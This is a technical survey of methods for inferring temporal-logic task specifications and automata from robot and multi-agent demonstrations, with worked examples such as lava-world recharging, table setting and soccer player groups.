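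### Searching a lattice of candidates

The program can find p quickly by checking each recording against the candidate. Finding q is harder, because the program must add up the probabilities of all the traces that satisfy the candidate. In general this problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. The search should therefore calculate q as rarely as possible, which the theorem allows.

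Suppose the candidates are "recharge within k steps" for every k from 1 to 100, and the ten runs take between 12 and 20 steps to recharge. All ten satisfy every deadline of 20 or more, so among those deadlines the program has to calculate q only for the deadline of 20. The number of successes can be anything from 0 to 10, so eleven calculations are enough for the whole list. A binary search finds the tightest deadline for each number of successes.

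Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidates in a lattice because most of them don't form a single list. For example, neither "avoid lava" nor "recharge" contains the other. The lattice is a diagram with the specification that no trace satisfies at the bottom and the one that every trace satisfies at the top. Links run upwards from each candidate to the wider ones it implies. The program works up from the bottom, counting how many demonstrations satisfy each candidate. If a candidate directly below has the same count, the same demonstrations satisfy both, so the wider one can't score higher and the program skips it. Otherwise it calculates q and keeps the best score so far.

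This requires a finite list of candidates with known links between them. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) instead searches among automata, which the next section explains.

### The recharge experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method in the lava world, where the robot already had the rule about lava and charging. A human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the extra rule that, after stepping in water, the robot must visit a drying tile before recharging.

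The program could recognise four kinds of tile: lava, water, drying and charging. It built candidate specifications from these using the operators "historically", "once" and "since", which are the past-time counterparts of "always", "eventually" and "until". The researchers removed the candidates that could never hold, which left 930, each joined to the known rule by "and". Some were strange, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before it enters lava.

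The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, about 18% of the total. It returned exactly the rule the operator meant to convey: whenever the robot is on a charging tile and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last visited a drying tile.

Each calculation of q took 0.4 seconds on average, so checking all 930 candidates would have taken only about six minutes. The saving matters more for larger concept classes. But the program also needs a record of which candidates imply which others, which the researchers produced with a logic solver. They concede that this step can be slow, though the resulting lattice can be reused in any world with the same four kinds of tile.

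The robot then had to satisfy both the known rule and the inferred one, a combination that still works after the designer removes the top-left charger. The experiment was a single trial in which the correct rule was among the candidates, so we can't tell from it how often the method would fail.

### Telling bad luck from bad choices

The score counts all failures equally, whether a robot heads straight for the charger and slips on the last step or never sets off.

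Kasenberg and Scheutz ran into a similar problem earlier, in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). Their method counts how many time steps would have to be skipped for a formula to hold, and compares the count for the demonstrations with the count for random behaviour. They tested it on a world with one good state and one bad state, where trying to reach the good state works only 1% of the time. The demonstrator wanted to be in the good state always, so it tried at every step, and in three runs of ten steps it succeeded once. When the score used only the states, the correct formula scored no better than one that can never be true, and 18 of 20 searches returned the impossible formula. When the score also used the demonstrator's actions, all 20 searches found the correct one. But the method took about nine hours on a cleaning task with only 77 states,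 and it assumes that no other agents are present.

The maximum-entropy model has a deeper flaw when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose a robot can go left, which always reaches the goal, or right, which reaches it half the time. A robot that chooses at random succeeds 75% of the time. The table shows what two models predict for a demonstrator who succeeds 90% of the time.

| Run | Random robot | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
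|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reaches the goal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right, lucky | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Right, unlucky | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under maximum entropy, a demonstrator who goes right is lucky three times out of four, although the true chance is one in two. In effect, the model treats the robot as if it could foresee the result before choosing. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same flaw in learned rewards. In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or a loss of 100. The flawed model treats the agent as if it could give up a small fixed amount of reward to choose the good outcome, so it can predict that the agent will take the shortcut even though the safe path is better on average.

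Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, corrects this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that each choice may depend on the states up to that moment but not on later ones. To succeed 90% of the time without foresight, the robot has to go left 80% of the time. The lucky and unlucky runs to the right are then equally likely, because the robot made the same choice in both. Both are less likely than under random behaviour, so even the lucky run is evidence against the goal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the principle to infer rewards in mean-field games, which model very large populations of agents.

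Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia applied this correction to specifications. The two models agree in an environment without chance. Every move in the parcel task works, so the simple score needs no correction there. With chance, the theorem about narrow specifications no longer holds, so the lattice search can no longer skip candidates safely. For example, the lucky run satisfies both "reach the goal" and "anything goes", but it is less likely under the narrower specification.

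### Working backwards from the end

To find the causal model's predictions, the program starts from the end of the episode. A finished trace is worth θ if it satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The program then works backwards through the possible histories:

- Where chance decides, the value is the average of the values that can follow, weighted by their probabilities.
- Where the agent decides, the value is V = ln Σ exp(Q), where Q is the value of each available action. The agent picks each action with probability exp(Q − V).

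The number θ measures how competent the demonstrator is. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ grows its policy approaches the best possible one. The program adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches p. In the example above, going left is worth θ and going right is worth θ/2. The robot goes left 80% of the time when exp(θ/2) = 4, so θ is about 2.8. The likelihood of a demonstration is then the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the chance events along the way.

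Success can depend on the whole history, so the program has to evaluate every possible history separately. With four moves and two possible outcomes per move, there are about 1.1 billion histories of 10 steps and about 10¹⁸ of 20 steps.

### Merging histories that no longer differ

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this growth by simplifying the tree of histories in two ways. First, they remove choices that make no difference to success. For example, once the robot has touched lava it has failed whatever it does next, so they replace everything after that point with a single "failed". Second, they keep only one copy of any identical parts of the tree. For example, two robots that reach the same tile at the same moment by different routes have the same possible futures, provided the same parts of the task remain.

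A finite automaton can track which parts remain, so the number of distinct situations at each moment is limited by the number of combinations of tile and automaton state, with some allowance for moves and chance events. This limit doesn't increase with the length of the episode, so the bound on the size of the simplified tree grows only in proportion to that length.

The program writes each move as a series of yes-or-no decisions and each chance event as a series of coin flips. A slip with probability 1/32, for example, takes five flips. The simplified tree is then a binary decision diagram (BDD), a standard data structure in program verification. Existing tools can build it from smaller diagrams without constructing the full tree. The program must add ln 2 to the value for each of the agent's yes-or-no decisions that it has removed, because two options of equal value v give ln(eᵛ + eᵛ) =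 v + ln 2.

The total running time is polynomial in the length of the episode and in the numbers of states, actions and automaton states. But it can grow exponentially with the number of coin flips per step, so very fine probabilities can make the computation slow. The polynomial bound also fails if the automaton has to remember the whole history. The number of joint states would be a further problem for a team, because ten robots in the six places of the parcel task have about 60 million joint positions.

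### What the causal model infers

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia first describe a robot that heads for a charging tile but slips and fails. Given only this failed run and an assumed success rate of 90%, the true task was more than three times as likely under the causal model as "anything goes", "avoid lava" alone or "recharge" alone. Under the older model, the true task necessarily ranked last. That model multiplies the likelihood of a failed run by 0.1/(1 − q), where q is the probability that random behaviour satisfies the candidate task, so the factor is smallest for the task that random behaviour is least likely to satisfy.

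In a second test, the robot moved on an 8-by-8 grid and slipped to the left with probability 1/32. It had to recharge within 10 steps, without touching lava or recharging while wet. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. In the other, the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table gives the logarithm of each candidate's likelihood relative to "anything goes".

| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
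|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Anything goes | 0 |
| Avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The true task was over 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up. "Avoid lava" alone explained the demonstrations much worse than random behaviour did, presumably because a robot with no other goal would have little reason to walk past the lava towards a charger.

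The diagrams were small, with at most 1,913 nodes each, and took no more than 2 seconds to build. A plain table of moments, tiles and moves would need 2,560 entries for every state of the automaton. But the program scored only these eight candidates, all supplied by the researchers, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how it should find its own.

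## How can a learner search among so many specifications?

According to *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, a program that has to find its own candidate specifications faces three difficulties. First, there are infinitely many possible tasks. With four tile colours as input, there are about 69 billion ways to fill in even a four-state automaton (many of them the same automaton with its states renumbered) and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for one with five states. Second, the program doesn't know in advance what it has to remember, such as whether the robot is wet. Third, it has no gradient to follow. A program that learns a reward can raise the lava penalty slightly and check whether the demonstrations become more likely, but "until" can't be changed gradually into "release".

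The methods below differ mainly in what the designer must supply or assume. None of the tests described involves agents demonstrating a task together.

### Filling in a template

The simplest remedy is to search only among formulas of a fixed shape. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use formulas with three parts, joined by "and":

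- conditions that must always hold, such as keeping one's wrists away from a centrepiece on a table
- subtasks that must eventually be completed, if the situation calls for them
- orders, each of which forbids completing one subtask before another.

The designer supplies the propositions and lists the possible conditions and subtasks. The program only has to choose which of them belong in the formula and in what order.

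This still leaves many candidates. In one test, people set a dinner table with up to eight pieces. There are 40,320 orders if the pieces must follow a single sequence, and 394,353 if they can form several separate sequences. Shah and colleagues also allow branching orders, in which a piece must precede everything on the branches below it, which gives about 4.8 million. Combining these branching orders with the choices of which pieces are required and whether to protect the centrepiece gives about 2.4 billion formulas. The designer chooses one of these three families of orders, each with its own prior.

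The likelihood is cruder than the one in the previous section. A formula with n clauses has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses, and the method treats them all as equally likely by chance. Each extra clause therefore doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. Ten successful demonstrations multiply the odds in favor of including a correct extra clause by 1,024, however easy the clause is to satisfy. Under the earlier score, ten demonstrations gave a factor of only 1.2 to a rule about avoiding a lava patch that a random robot would avoid 98% of the time. The shortcut removes the need to model the environment, but it gives too much credit to rules that are hard to break.

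The program explores the formulas by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that tends to spend more time at probable formulas. After 10,000 samples it returns a distribution over formulas, so the designer can see the alternatives as well as the most probable one. A walk of fixed length may still miss the best formula, and more sampling can't find a task that doesn't fit the template. For example, with propositions only for tile colours, the template can't express the rule that a robot must dry off after stepping in water, because that rule takes effect partway through a run.

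Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting the dinner table. The true task was to place the required pieces without reaching into the centrepiece's space, and to put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. When the prior allowed separate sequences, the true formula was among the five most probable in every test. When the prior allowed branching orders, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Four demonstrations broke that rule, so it probably reflects a common habit.

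The choice of prior mattered in simulation too. When the task was to visit four places in a fixed order, the learner found the exact formula using the prior over separate sequences, with enough demonstrations, but still failed to find it using the branching prior with 30. Inference took about 10 minutes for five demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

### What a detour reveals

A demonstrator who wants to save effort probably has a reason for any detour. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies an unknown LTL formula at close to the lowest possible cost, for example by taking nearly the shortest path. The designer supplies successful demonstrations, a model of how the robot moves, a form for the cost function, and a limit on how far the demonstrator's cost may exceed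 the minimum.

The method can infer where the regions behind the propositions lie, as well as the formula. For this it uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is locally optimal. Suppose a path x has cost c(x) and must satisfy constraints of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. At a local optimum there are multipliers μᵢ ≥ 0 for which

∇c(x) + Σ μᵢ ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, and μᵢ gᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

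In the first equation, the push of the constraints balances the pull of the cost. The second lets a constraint push only where the path touches its boundary. So if a path that should be as short as possible bends in the middle of an empty floor, the boundary of some region must pass through the bend. The program looks for region shapes that satisfy these equations for every recording, or come as close as possible if the recordings are imperfect.

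The equations alone can't settle the formula, because a trivial formula that is always true also accepts every recording. The program therefore searches for counterexamples:

1. It proposes a formula of a given length that the recordings satisfy, starting with the shortest.
2. A planner looks for a path that satisfies this formula at a much lower cost than the demonstrator's.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that path as a failure and returns to step 1. If it finds none, the program returns the formula.
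4. Whenever no formula of the current length fits, the program allows a longer one.

Suppose a robot walks 12 metres, past the goal to a coffee machine and then back to the goal. The candidate specification "visit both, in any order" would allow a route of 9 metres. If the robot's path is at most 10% longer than necessary, the shortest correct path is at least 10.9 metres. The 9-metre route must therefore violate the true specification, and the next candidate must exclude it.

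Chou and colleagues ran a similar test in which a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order. From one demonstration on one map, the program missed the rule that coffee comes before the goal, because the shortest path visited them in that order anyway. It learned the rule after a second demonstration, on a map where the robot had to double back.

Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the recordings, if one exists. The proof assumes that the planner always finds a lower-cost path when there is one, that the recordings are locally optimal, and that the true task is within the range the program searches. The shortest consistent formula can still be weaker than the true one, as the single-map test shows. The planner they used for robots with complicated dynamics can miss paths, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their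 harder tests. If the weights in the cost function are also unknown, the search may never finish.

In one of those tests, a person in virtual reality demonstrated twice how a seven-jointed arm should press a tap's button, pick up a cup and carry it to a customer. After the pick-up, the arm also had to satisfy a constraint on its gripper's pose. The program recovered this task on its third candidate, and each round took 30 minutes. Both demonstrations passed through an irrelevant handover region, but the program left it out because passing through it did not increase the cost.

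To make the search faster, Chou and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator never makes a costly visit or detour that the task doesn't require. With this assumption, the program learned a drone's surveillance task from four demonstrations in 44 minutes, including the regions and the cost weights. With only one demonstration, it confused one of the places to visit with the building to avoid. Because of the assumption, the program may also infer a requirement that doesn't exist if a demonstrator takes a longer route out of habit.

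### Inventing examples to learn from

Finding a small automaton is much easier with a set of runs labelled as successes and failures, because existing solvers can then do it. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), the program makes up these labelled runs itself. The method needs a planner that predicts how a demonstrator would behave under any candidate task, and a sampler that proposes automata consistent with the labels so far. The tests used the causal model from the previous section as the planner.

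The test world is an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 at each move. In one experiment, the program already has the rule "avoid lava and reach a charger" and gets a single, unfinished recording. The robot tries to go left, slips into water, visits a drying tile and then heads downwards. The search proceeds as follows:

1. The sampler proposes an automaton. Suppose it contains only the known rule.
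2. The planner calculates how likely each recorded move is under that task. The detour to the drying tile is surprising, because the robot could have gone straight from the water to a charger.
3. The program finds the point on the recording where a change of task would reduce this surprise the most. Here that is the point where the robot turned towards the drying tile.
4. It draws a path that leaves the recording at that point and succeeds under the candidate, such as a direct route to the charger. It then labels that path a failure.
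5. The sampler looks for small automata that agree with the new label, and the cycle repeats.

The smallest automata that agree include ones that require a wet robot to dry off before charging, which is the missing rule.

Step 3 gives the search a gradient, which it otherwise lacks because an automaton can't change gradually. The program instead considers gradual changes in the value that the planner assigns to leaving the recording at each point. It calculates how a small increase in each of these values would affect surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the recording's probability.

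Suppose a recording has two choices and no wind. Under the candidate task, the planner gives the robot a 60% chance of deviating from the recording at the first choice. If the robot follows the recording there, it has a 30% chance of deviating at the second.

| Point | Gradient of surprise | What would make the recording less surprising |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.60 | Make leaving here less valuable |
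| Second choice | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Make leaving here less valuable |
| End of the recording | 0.4 × 0.7 − 1 = −0.72 | Make what comes at the end more valuable |

Where the gradient is positive, the program picks a path that the candidate accepts and labels it a failure. Where the gradient is negative, the program picks a path that the candidate rejects and labels it a success. If the candidate already accepts the complete recording, there is nothing to change in the last row, so the first choice is the best place to intervene. The program can also intervene where wind might have blown the robot off course after an action. The gradient for that outcome is negative, and relabelling such a path as a success makes the action look less risky.

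The published formula for choosing a point contains a sign error. It makes the probability of each point proportional to exp(−|g|/β), where g is the gradient and β a temperature. With the experiments' value of β = 1/500, the program would almost always choose the second point in the table over the first, although a change at the second point helps least. In the paper's worked example, the program picks the point with the largest gradient, so the intended rule must be exp(|g|/β). An infinite β makes every point equally likely with either sign, and the researchers use that setting as a baseline.

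A new label can also change the automaton in ways that make the recording more surprising, because the automaton has to classify every other path too. DISS therefore scores each candidate by its size plus its surprise and uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. At the starting temperature of 101, it would accept a candidate that scores 10 points worse about 91% of the time. The temperature then falls, and every ten rounds the search returns to one of the best candidates so far. The method is not guaranteed to find the best automaton.

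DISS found a probable automaton from the one unfinished recording in fewer than six rounds. In a second experiment, it had two complete recordings, one of which showed the agent going directly to a charger. It had no known rule, so it had to search among all automata over the four colours. It recovered the drying rule and learned that lava means failure. The table gives run times in seconds.

| Search method | One unfinished recording, known rule | Two complete recordings, no known rule |
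|---|---|---|
| DISS | 353 | 542 |
| DISS with points chosen at random | 464 | 764 |
| Trying automata in order of size | 820 | 617 |

DISS found better candidates than both baselines, and in fewer rounds. The researchers prefer to compare rounds because most of the time was spent running the planner for each new automaton, and the baselines tried more automata. The random baseline still uses the sign of the gradient, so its search is fairly well guided.

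The learned automata differed from the true one on sequences of tiles that are hard to tell apart on this grid within 15 steps (a later section covers tasks that demonstrations can't distinguish). The program also deleted blank tiles from the labelled paths and reduced repeated colours to one, which helped by steering it away from rules that count steps.

### Folding recordings into an automaton

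A program can avoid planning by building the automaton directly from recorded demonstrations. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) start from a camera's record of where objects are. Their program groups positions that occur often and treats each group as a sub-goal, such as "the red block is in its place". Each demonstration then becomes a sequence of sub-goals, and the automaton has one state for each set of completed sub-goals that occurs in the recordings.

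Two demonstrations that complete the same sub-goals in a different order thus arrive at the same state, and the robot can continue from there as either demonstration did. For example, two stacks of two blocks can be built in six valid orders, but four well-chosen demonstrations are enough for the automaton to accept all six. The program counts how often the demonstrators took each transition, turns the counts into probabilities and treats them as preferences. The robot follows the most probable available transition. In a test on a real arm, with an automaton learned from nine demonstrations of this task, the yellow block was missing when the robot needed it, so the robot worked on another sub-goal first.

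Baert and colleagues' automaton-building step takes time proportional to the number of demonstrations. When they gave the same sequences to a method that searches for automata with a logic solver, it ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. But the states in their own automata record only which sub-goals are complete, and each sub-goal counts once. Such an automaton can't require a robot to dry off a second time if it gets wet again, and it can't enforce safety rules.

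*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general method that can represent such rules. The method arranges the recordings in a tree that branches wherever they differ, then merges states of the tree when their continuations look similar enough. A setting called α controls how readily it merges them.

For example, suppose seven demonstrations go straight to the charger and three go through water and then over a drying tile before reaching the charger. If the program merges the state after drying with the start, the automaton correctly allows a robot to get wet and dry off any number of times. The merged state has thirteen departures, ten to the charger and three into water, so the transition probabilities become 10/13 and 3/13. If the program instead merges the state after water with the start, the automaton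 allows a wet robot to charge.

To prevent this, the designer writes safety rules as formulas of the form "never do this", and the program turns them into a safety automaton. The program then labels each state of the tree with a state of this automaton, in this case "wet" or "dry", and merges only states with the same label. The start is dry and the state after water is wet, so the program does not merge them. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if no demonstration breaks the safety rules, no run that the learned automaton accepts will break them.

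The program could instead learn first and delete the unsafe transitions afterwards, but the remaining probabilities would then need rescaling and would reflect the demonstrations less well. In one test, this approach was faster than enforcing the rules during learning, but the average error in the probabilities was about 22 times as large. The automaton was also larger, with 13 states, because it had to include most of the safety automaton.

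Watanabe and colleagues also tested their program on the five recharging demonstrations that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had used. With α at 0.4 and no safety rules, it inferred in less than 0.01 seconds that the robot must dry off before charging, while the earlier search took 95 seconds. But it also inferred that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot did so in every demonstration that used the tile. The earlier method couldn't make this mistake because it had no "next" operator. With α at 4, the program merged too much and kept only "reach a charger". Adding safety rules fixed that, but those rules already barred a wet robot from charging until it had dried, so this part of the test doesn't show that the program can infer the drying rule. How to choose α remains an open problem.

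### When the surroundings can move

The learned automaton can guide a robot in a world that differs from the one in the demonstrations. Watanabe and colleagues model that world as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns, assuming that the environment always makes the worst move for the robot. Their algorithm combines the game with the automaton to find strategies, if any exist, that complete the learned task whatever the environment does.

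Often no strategy is best in every respect. In one test, an underwater vehicle had to visit a shipwreck and catch a school of fish that could swim away, while avoiding another vehicle. Its strategies differed in energy use and in preference cost, which is the negative logarithm of the run's probability under the learned automaton. One strategy guaranteed using at most 40 units of energy, with a preference cost of at most 40.72. Another could use up to 59 units of energy but had a preference cost of at most 20.01. The designer can choose between them. In 1,000 simulations with random environment behaviour, the vehicle always completed the task within the guaranteed limits.

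The limits depend on what the environment is allowed to do. In a cocktail-making test, a person could borrow bottles that a robot arm needed, but had to return each one within two of the robot's actions and couldn't borrow the same bottle twice. Without these restrictions, the person could keep a bottle and no strategy would finish the drink. The calculation also grows with the size of the game. For the vehicle, finding the available trade-offs took about 18 minutes, while learning an automaton from five demonstrations took a fraction of a second.

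### Recordings with wrong readings

These methods can still work when a demonstration fails. DISS doesn't assume that its recordings are successes, and Shah and colleagues give a small probability to demonstrations that break a candidate formula. Wrong sensor readings, however, can make a good run indistinguishable from a failed one. If the plate's sensor misses A's single press in run 2 of the parcel task, the recording of this good run has the same propositions as the recording of the failed run 3, so no formula can accept one and reject the other.

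*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) lets the program correct a limited number of readings. The program groups each recording with every trace that differs from it in at most k true-or-false values. It then searches for the shortest formula that fits at least one trace from each group, although the designer can let it ignore a small share of the groups. The program needs recordings labelled as failures as well as successes.

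With k = 1, the program can restore the missing press in run 2 and leave run 3 alone, so `eventually press_A` separates them. But `eventually parcel_B` also fits, because the program may instead treat run 3's one reading of the parcel as an error. The even shorter formula `press_A`, which means that A is on the plate at the first moment, fits if the program wrongly changes the first reading in run 2, when A was really in the depot. The groups of possible traces also grow quickly with k. Run 2 has eight moments and five propositions, which gives 41 possible traces for k = 1 and over 100,000 for k = 4.

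Fahim and colleagues compared their method with an existing learner that allows for wrong labels but assumes the readings are correct. They gave both methods hints about which propositions the formula must contain. Their method often came closer to the true formula but never recovered it exactly. In one set of tests, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next moment. In three of the four tests, their method inferred that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied. A controller could satisfy that rule by never turning the air conditioning on. Their method took up to 73 seconds on these tests, while the existing learner with the same hints took at most 2.3 seconds.

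The table compares the four search strategies.

| Strategy | Main inputs besides demonstrations | Result | Guarantee | Time in one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (Shah and colleagues) | Propositions, possible conditions and subtasks, a prior over orders | Distribution over formulas | None for a search of limited length | 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations |
| Optimality conditions (Chou and colleagues) | Robot dynamics, form of the cost, limit on waste | Formula, and regions if unknown | Shortest consistent formula, if the planner is complete | 30 minutes per candidate for 2 demonstrations |
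| Conjectured examples (*Demonstration Informed Specification Search*) | Propositions, model of the environment, assumed competence | Automata scored by size and surprise | None | 542 seconds for 2 demonstrations |
| Merging with safety rules (Watanabe and colleagues) | Propositions, merging threshold, safety rules | Automaton with preferences | No accepted run breaks the safety rules | Under 0.01 seconds for 5 demonstrations, without safety rules |

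The times come from different tasks and computers, but those differences don't fully explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. Merging is also faster because it never calculates what else the demonstrator could have done. As a result, it can't detect when a robot reached the charger in one step only because the charger was next to the drying tile.

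## How is a team's shared task inferred from joint demonstrations?

If robots A and B share a goal, a program can treat them as a single teacher and apply the methods of the last two sections to their joint traces, but the evidence becomes harder to interpret.

One problem is that the number of possible joint sequences grows exponentially with the number of robots. A robot with four moves has 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves, two robots have about 4.3 billion joint sequences, and three have about 280 trillion. A program that calculates a random-satisfaction probability has to account for all of them. Larger teams also fail more often. If each of ten robots independently does its part correctly 90% of the time, the whole team succeeds in about 35% of runs, and a program that doesn't yet have the task specification can't identify which robots made mistakes in the failed runs.

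Larger teams also produce more unintended patterns. Suppose each robot has to reach its own place and the order of arrival doesn't matter. If both orders are equally likely, any two robots have a 1 in 16 chance of arriving in the same order in all of five recordings. The number of pairs grows from one in a team of two to 45 in a team of ten, so in a team of ten, nearly three pairs on average will keep an order that a program could mistake for a rule.

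Roles cause a similar problem. If A presses the plate in every recording, the program can't determine whether the task requires A or any robot could do it. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten jobs to ten robots, one each. If the demonstrators always use the same assignment, a formula that names the robot for each job fits the recordings as well as one that allows swaps. The named version is narrower, so it gets a better random-satisfaction score.

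### Did they have to arrive together?

An invented example shows how strong this preference can be. A has to reach the plate and B has to reach a charger, and in all five joint demonstrations they arrive at the same moment. Robots that moved at random would satisfy "each robot reaches its place" with probability 0.2 and "they arrive together" with probability 0.02. Compared with random behaviour, each demonstration is 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely if the demonstrators were attempting the first specification, and 1/0.02 = 50 times as likely if they were attempting the second. If both specifications were equally plausible beforehand, the five demonstrations favour "they arrive together" by a factor of (50/5)⁵ = 10⁵.

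Timing is sometimes part of the task, as in the buttons task of Neary and colleagues, where two agents have to press the red button at the same time. But A and B may also arrive together because they set off together and their routes are equally long.

The factor of 100,000 is large because the score compares the demonstrators with random robots, which rarely arrive at the same moment. A better comparison would be with competent robots that have no reason to coordinate. If such robots arrive together 60% of the time on this map, the five recordings favour the narrower reading by a factor of only (1/0.6)⁵, or about 13. If they always arrive together, the recordings are no evidence for it.

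The designer can correct the mistake by varying the demonstrations. If she moves the charger further away, robots that don't need to coordinate will arrive at different times, while robots that must arrive together will wait for each other. But she may need several such runs, because the score allows for demonstrators who sometimes fail. The table assumes that the two chance probabilities stay the same on the new maps.

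| Staggered runs added to the original five | Factor in favour of "they arrive together" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 63 |
| 3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.36 |

Up to the third staggered run, the program favors the explanation that the demonstrators were trying to arrive together and failed. If the designer specifies that every recording is a success, a single staggered run rules out that explanation.

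She can also use a prior that favours simple formulas. If each symbol in a formula costs 3 bits, an extra clause of six symbols makes the formula 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times less probable before she sees any recordings. Each coincidence multiplies the evidence for the clause by ten, so the prior outweighs five coincidences but not six. If all the recordings share the same accident, a fixed prior therefore only delays the error.

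The quickest remedy is to ask the demonstrator whether a run would still count if B arrived a minute late. If nobody can answer, the program can at least help choose the next demonstration. According to Shah and colleagues, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki extended their template method in this way in 2023, varying the environment so that the expert would give more diverse and informative demonstrations.

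### Counting agents instead of naming them

A formula that counts agents, as CaTL+ formulas do, need not fix their roles. *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (Xu and Julius, 2016) introduced such a logic, CensusSTL, and a program that infers its formulas from a group's recorded movements.

A CensusSTL formula has two layers. The inner formula is an ordinary STL formula about one agent, such as "be in the lobby for at least 20 minutes in every hour". The outer formula is an STL formula about how many agents in a subgroup satisfy the inner formula at each moment, such as "from 10am to 2pm, at least three police officers satisfy the inner formula".

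The program infers the inner formula first. The user chooses one of four shapes: several subtasks in sequence, at least one of several subtasks at every moment, one subtask repeated at regular intervals, or one subtask whenever another occurs. The program then adjusts the time limits and the boundaries of the regions involved. Nobody has labelled the recordings as good or bad, so it needs some other sign that it has found a real task. Xu and Julius use three:

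- The number of agents doing the task should not jump about from one moment to the next.
- Agents should do the task often.
- The regions should stay close to the ones the user suggested.

Without the last condition, "be somewhere on the field" would beat every other task, because everybody does it all the time. The program adds up the three measures, using weights the user sets. It searches for the best total with particle swarm optimisation, which moves 200 trial settings at once towards the best ones found so far.

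Next the program divides the agents into subgroups. There are 9,330 ways to divide ten agents into three groups, so instead of trying them all, the program looks for two patterns, which Xu and Julius illustrate with eight people moving furniture. In a "similar" group, everybody does the task at the same time, as when three people carry furniture for two hours and three others take over for the next two. In a "complementary" group, the people working change over time but their number stays constant. The table shows their example of a complementary group.

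| Person | Hours in which they carry furniture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 6, 8 |
| 8 | 3, 8 |

None of these rows looks regular, but in every hour exactly one of persons 1 to 4 and exactly two of persons 5 to 8 are carrying. Recordings of any one person would not reveal this pattern.

To find such groups, the program links agents in sets and gives each link a weight. For similar groups, the weight is the share of time that everyone in the set is doing the task at once. For complementary groups, it is the inverse of the variance in the number of agents doing the task, so a set in which that number stays constant gets a very large weight. Existing software then splits the agents where the links are weakest. The complementary version links every possible set of agents, which means 1,023 sets for ten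 agents and over a billion for thirty.

Finally, the program infers the outer formula, which always has the form "whenever this count occurs, that count follows". This form has eight versions, which differ in whether the first count must last for a while and whether the second must last, recur or merely happen at some point. The program favours formulas that are accurate, apply often and give precise numbers. For the furniture movers who work in shifts, it infers that whenever all three people in the first group have carried for two hours, all three in the second group carry for the next two.

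### One soccer match

Xu and Julius tested the program on a match between Tromsø IL and Anzhi Makhachkala in November 2013, in which the Tromsø players wore position sensors. They used data from the ten outfield players, with about 13 minutes of the first half for inference and just under 5 minutes for validation. They looked for the task of running back to defend after an attack breaks down.

The result depended heavily on the weights. When the weight on staying close to the suggested regions was low, the program placed the "attacking" and "defending" regions so that they overlapped, and a player could satisfy the formula by standing still in the overlap. With a higher weight, it produced a sensible inner formula, in which a player spends two seconds in a region of the opponents' half and within ten seconds begins a stay of at least two seconds in a region of his own half.

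The program set aside three players who rarely ran back and divided the other seven into similar groups. One group included players 13 and 16, and another included players 6, 7 and 8. For the complementary pattern, it divided all ten players into a group of four and a group of six. The table shows how often some of the inferred formulas held.

| Whenever these players are running back | This follows | Inference data | Validation data |
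|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 13 and 16 | At least one of 6, 7 and 8 is running back throughout the period from 7 to 9 seconds later | 81% | 50% |
| Both 13 and 16, for two seconds | Within 20 seconds, at least two of 6, 7 and 8 run back for three seconds | 100% | 71% |
| At least one of 13 and 16 | Within 34 seconds, at least two of 6, 7 and 8 are running back | 100% | 100% |
| One to three of the group of four, and one or two of the group of six | Within 22 seconds, exactly one of each group is running back | 100% | 100% |

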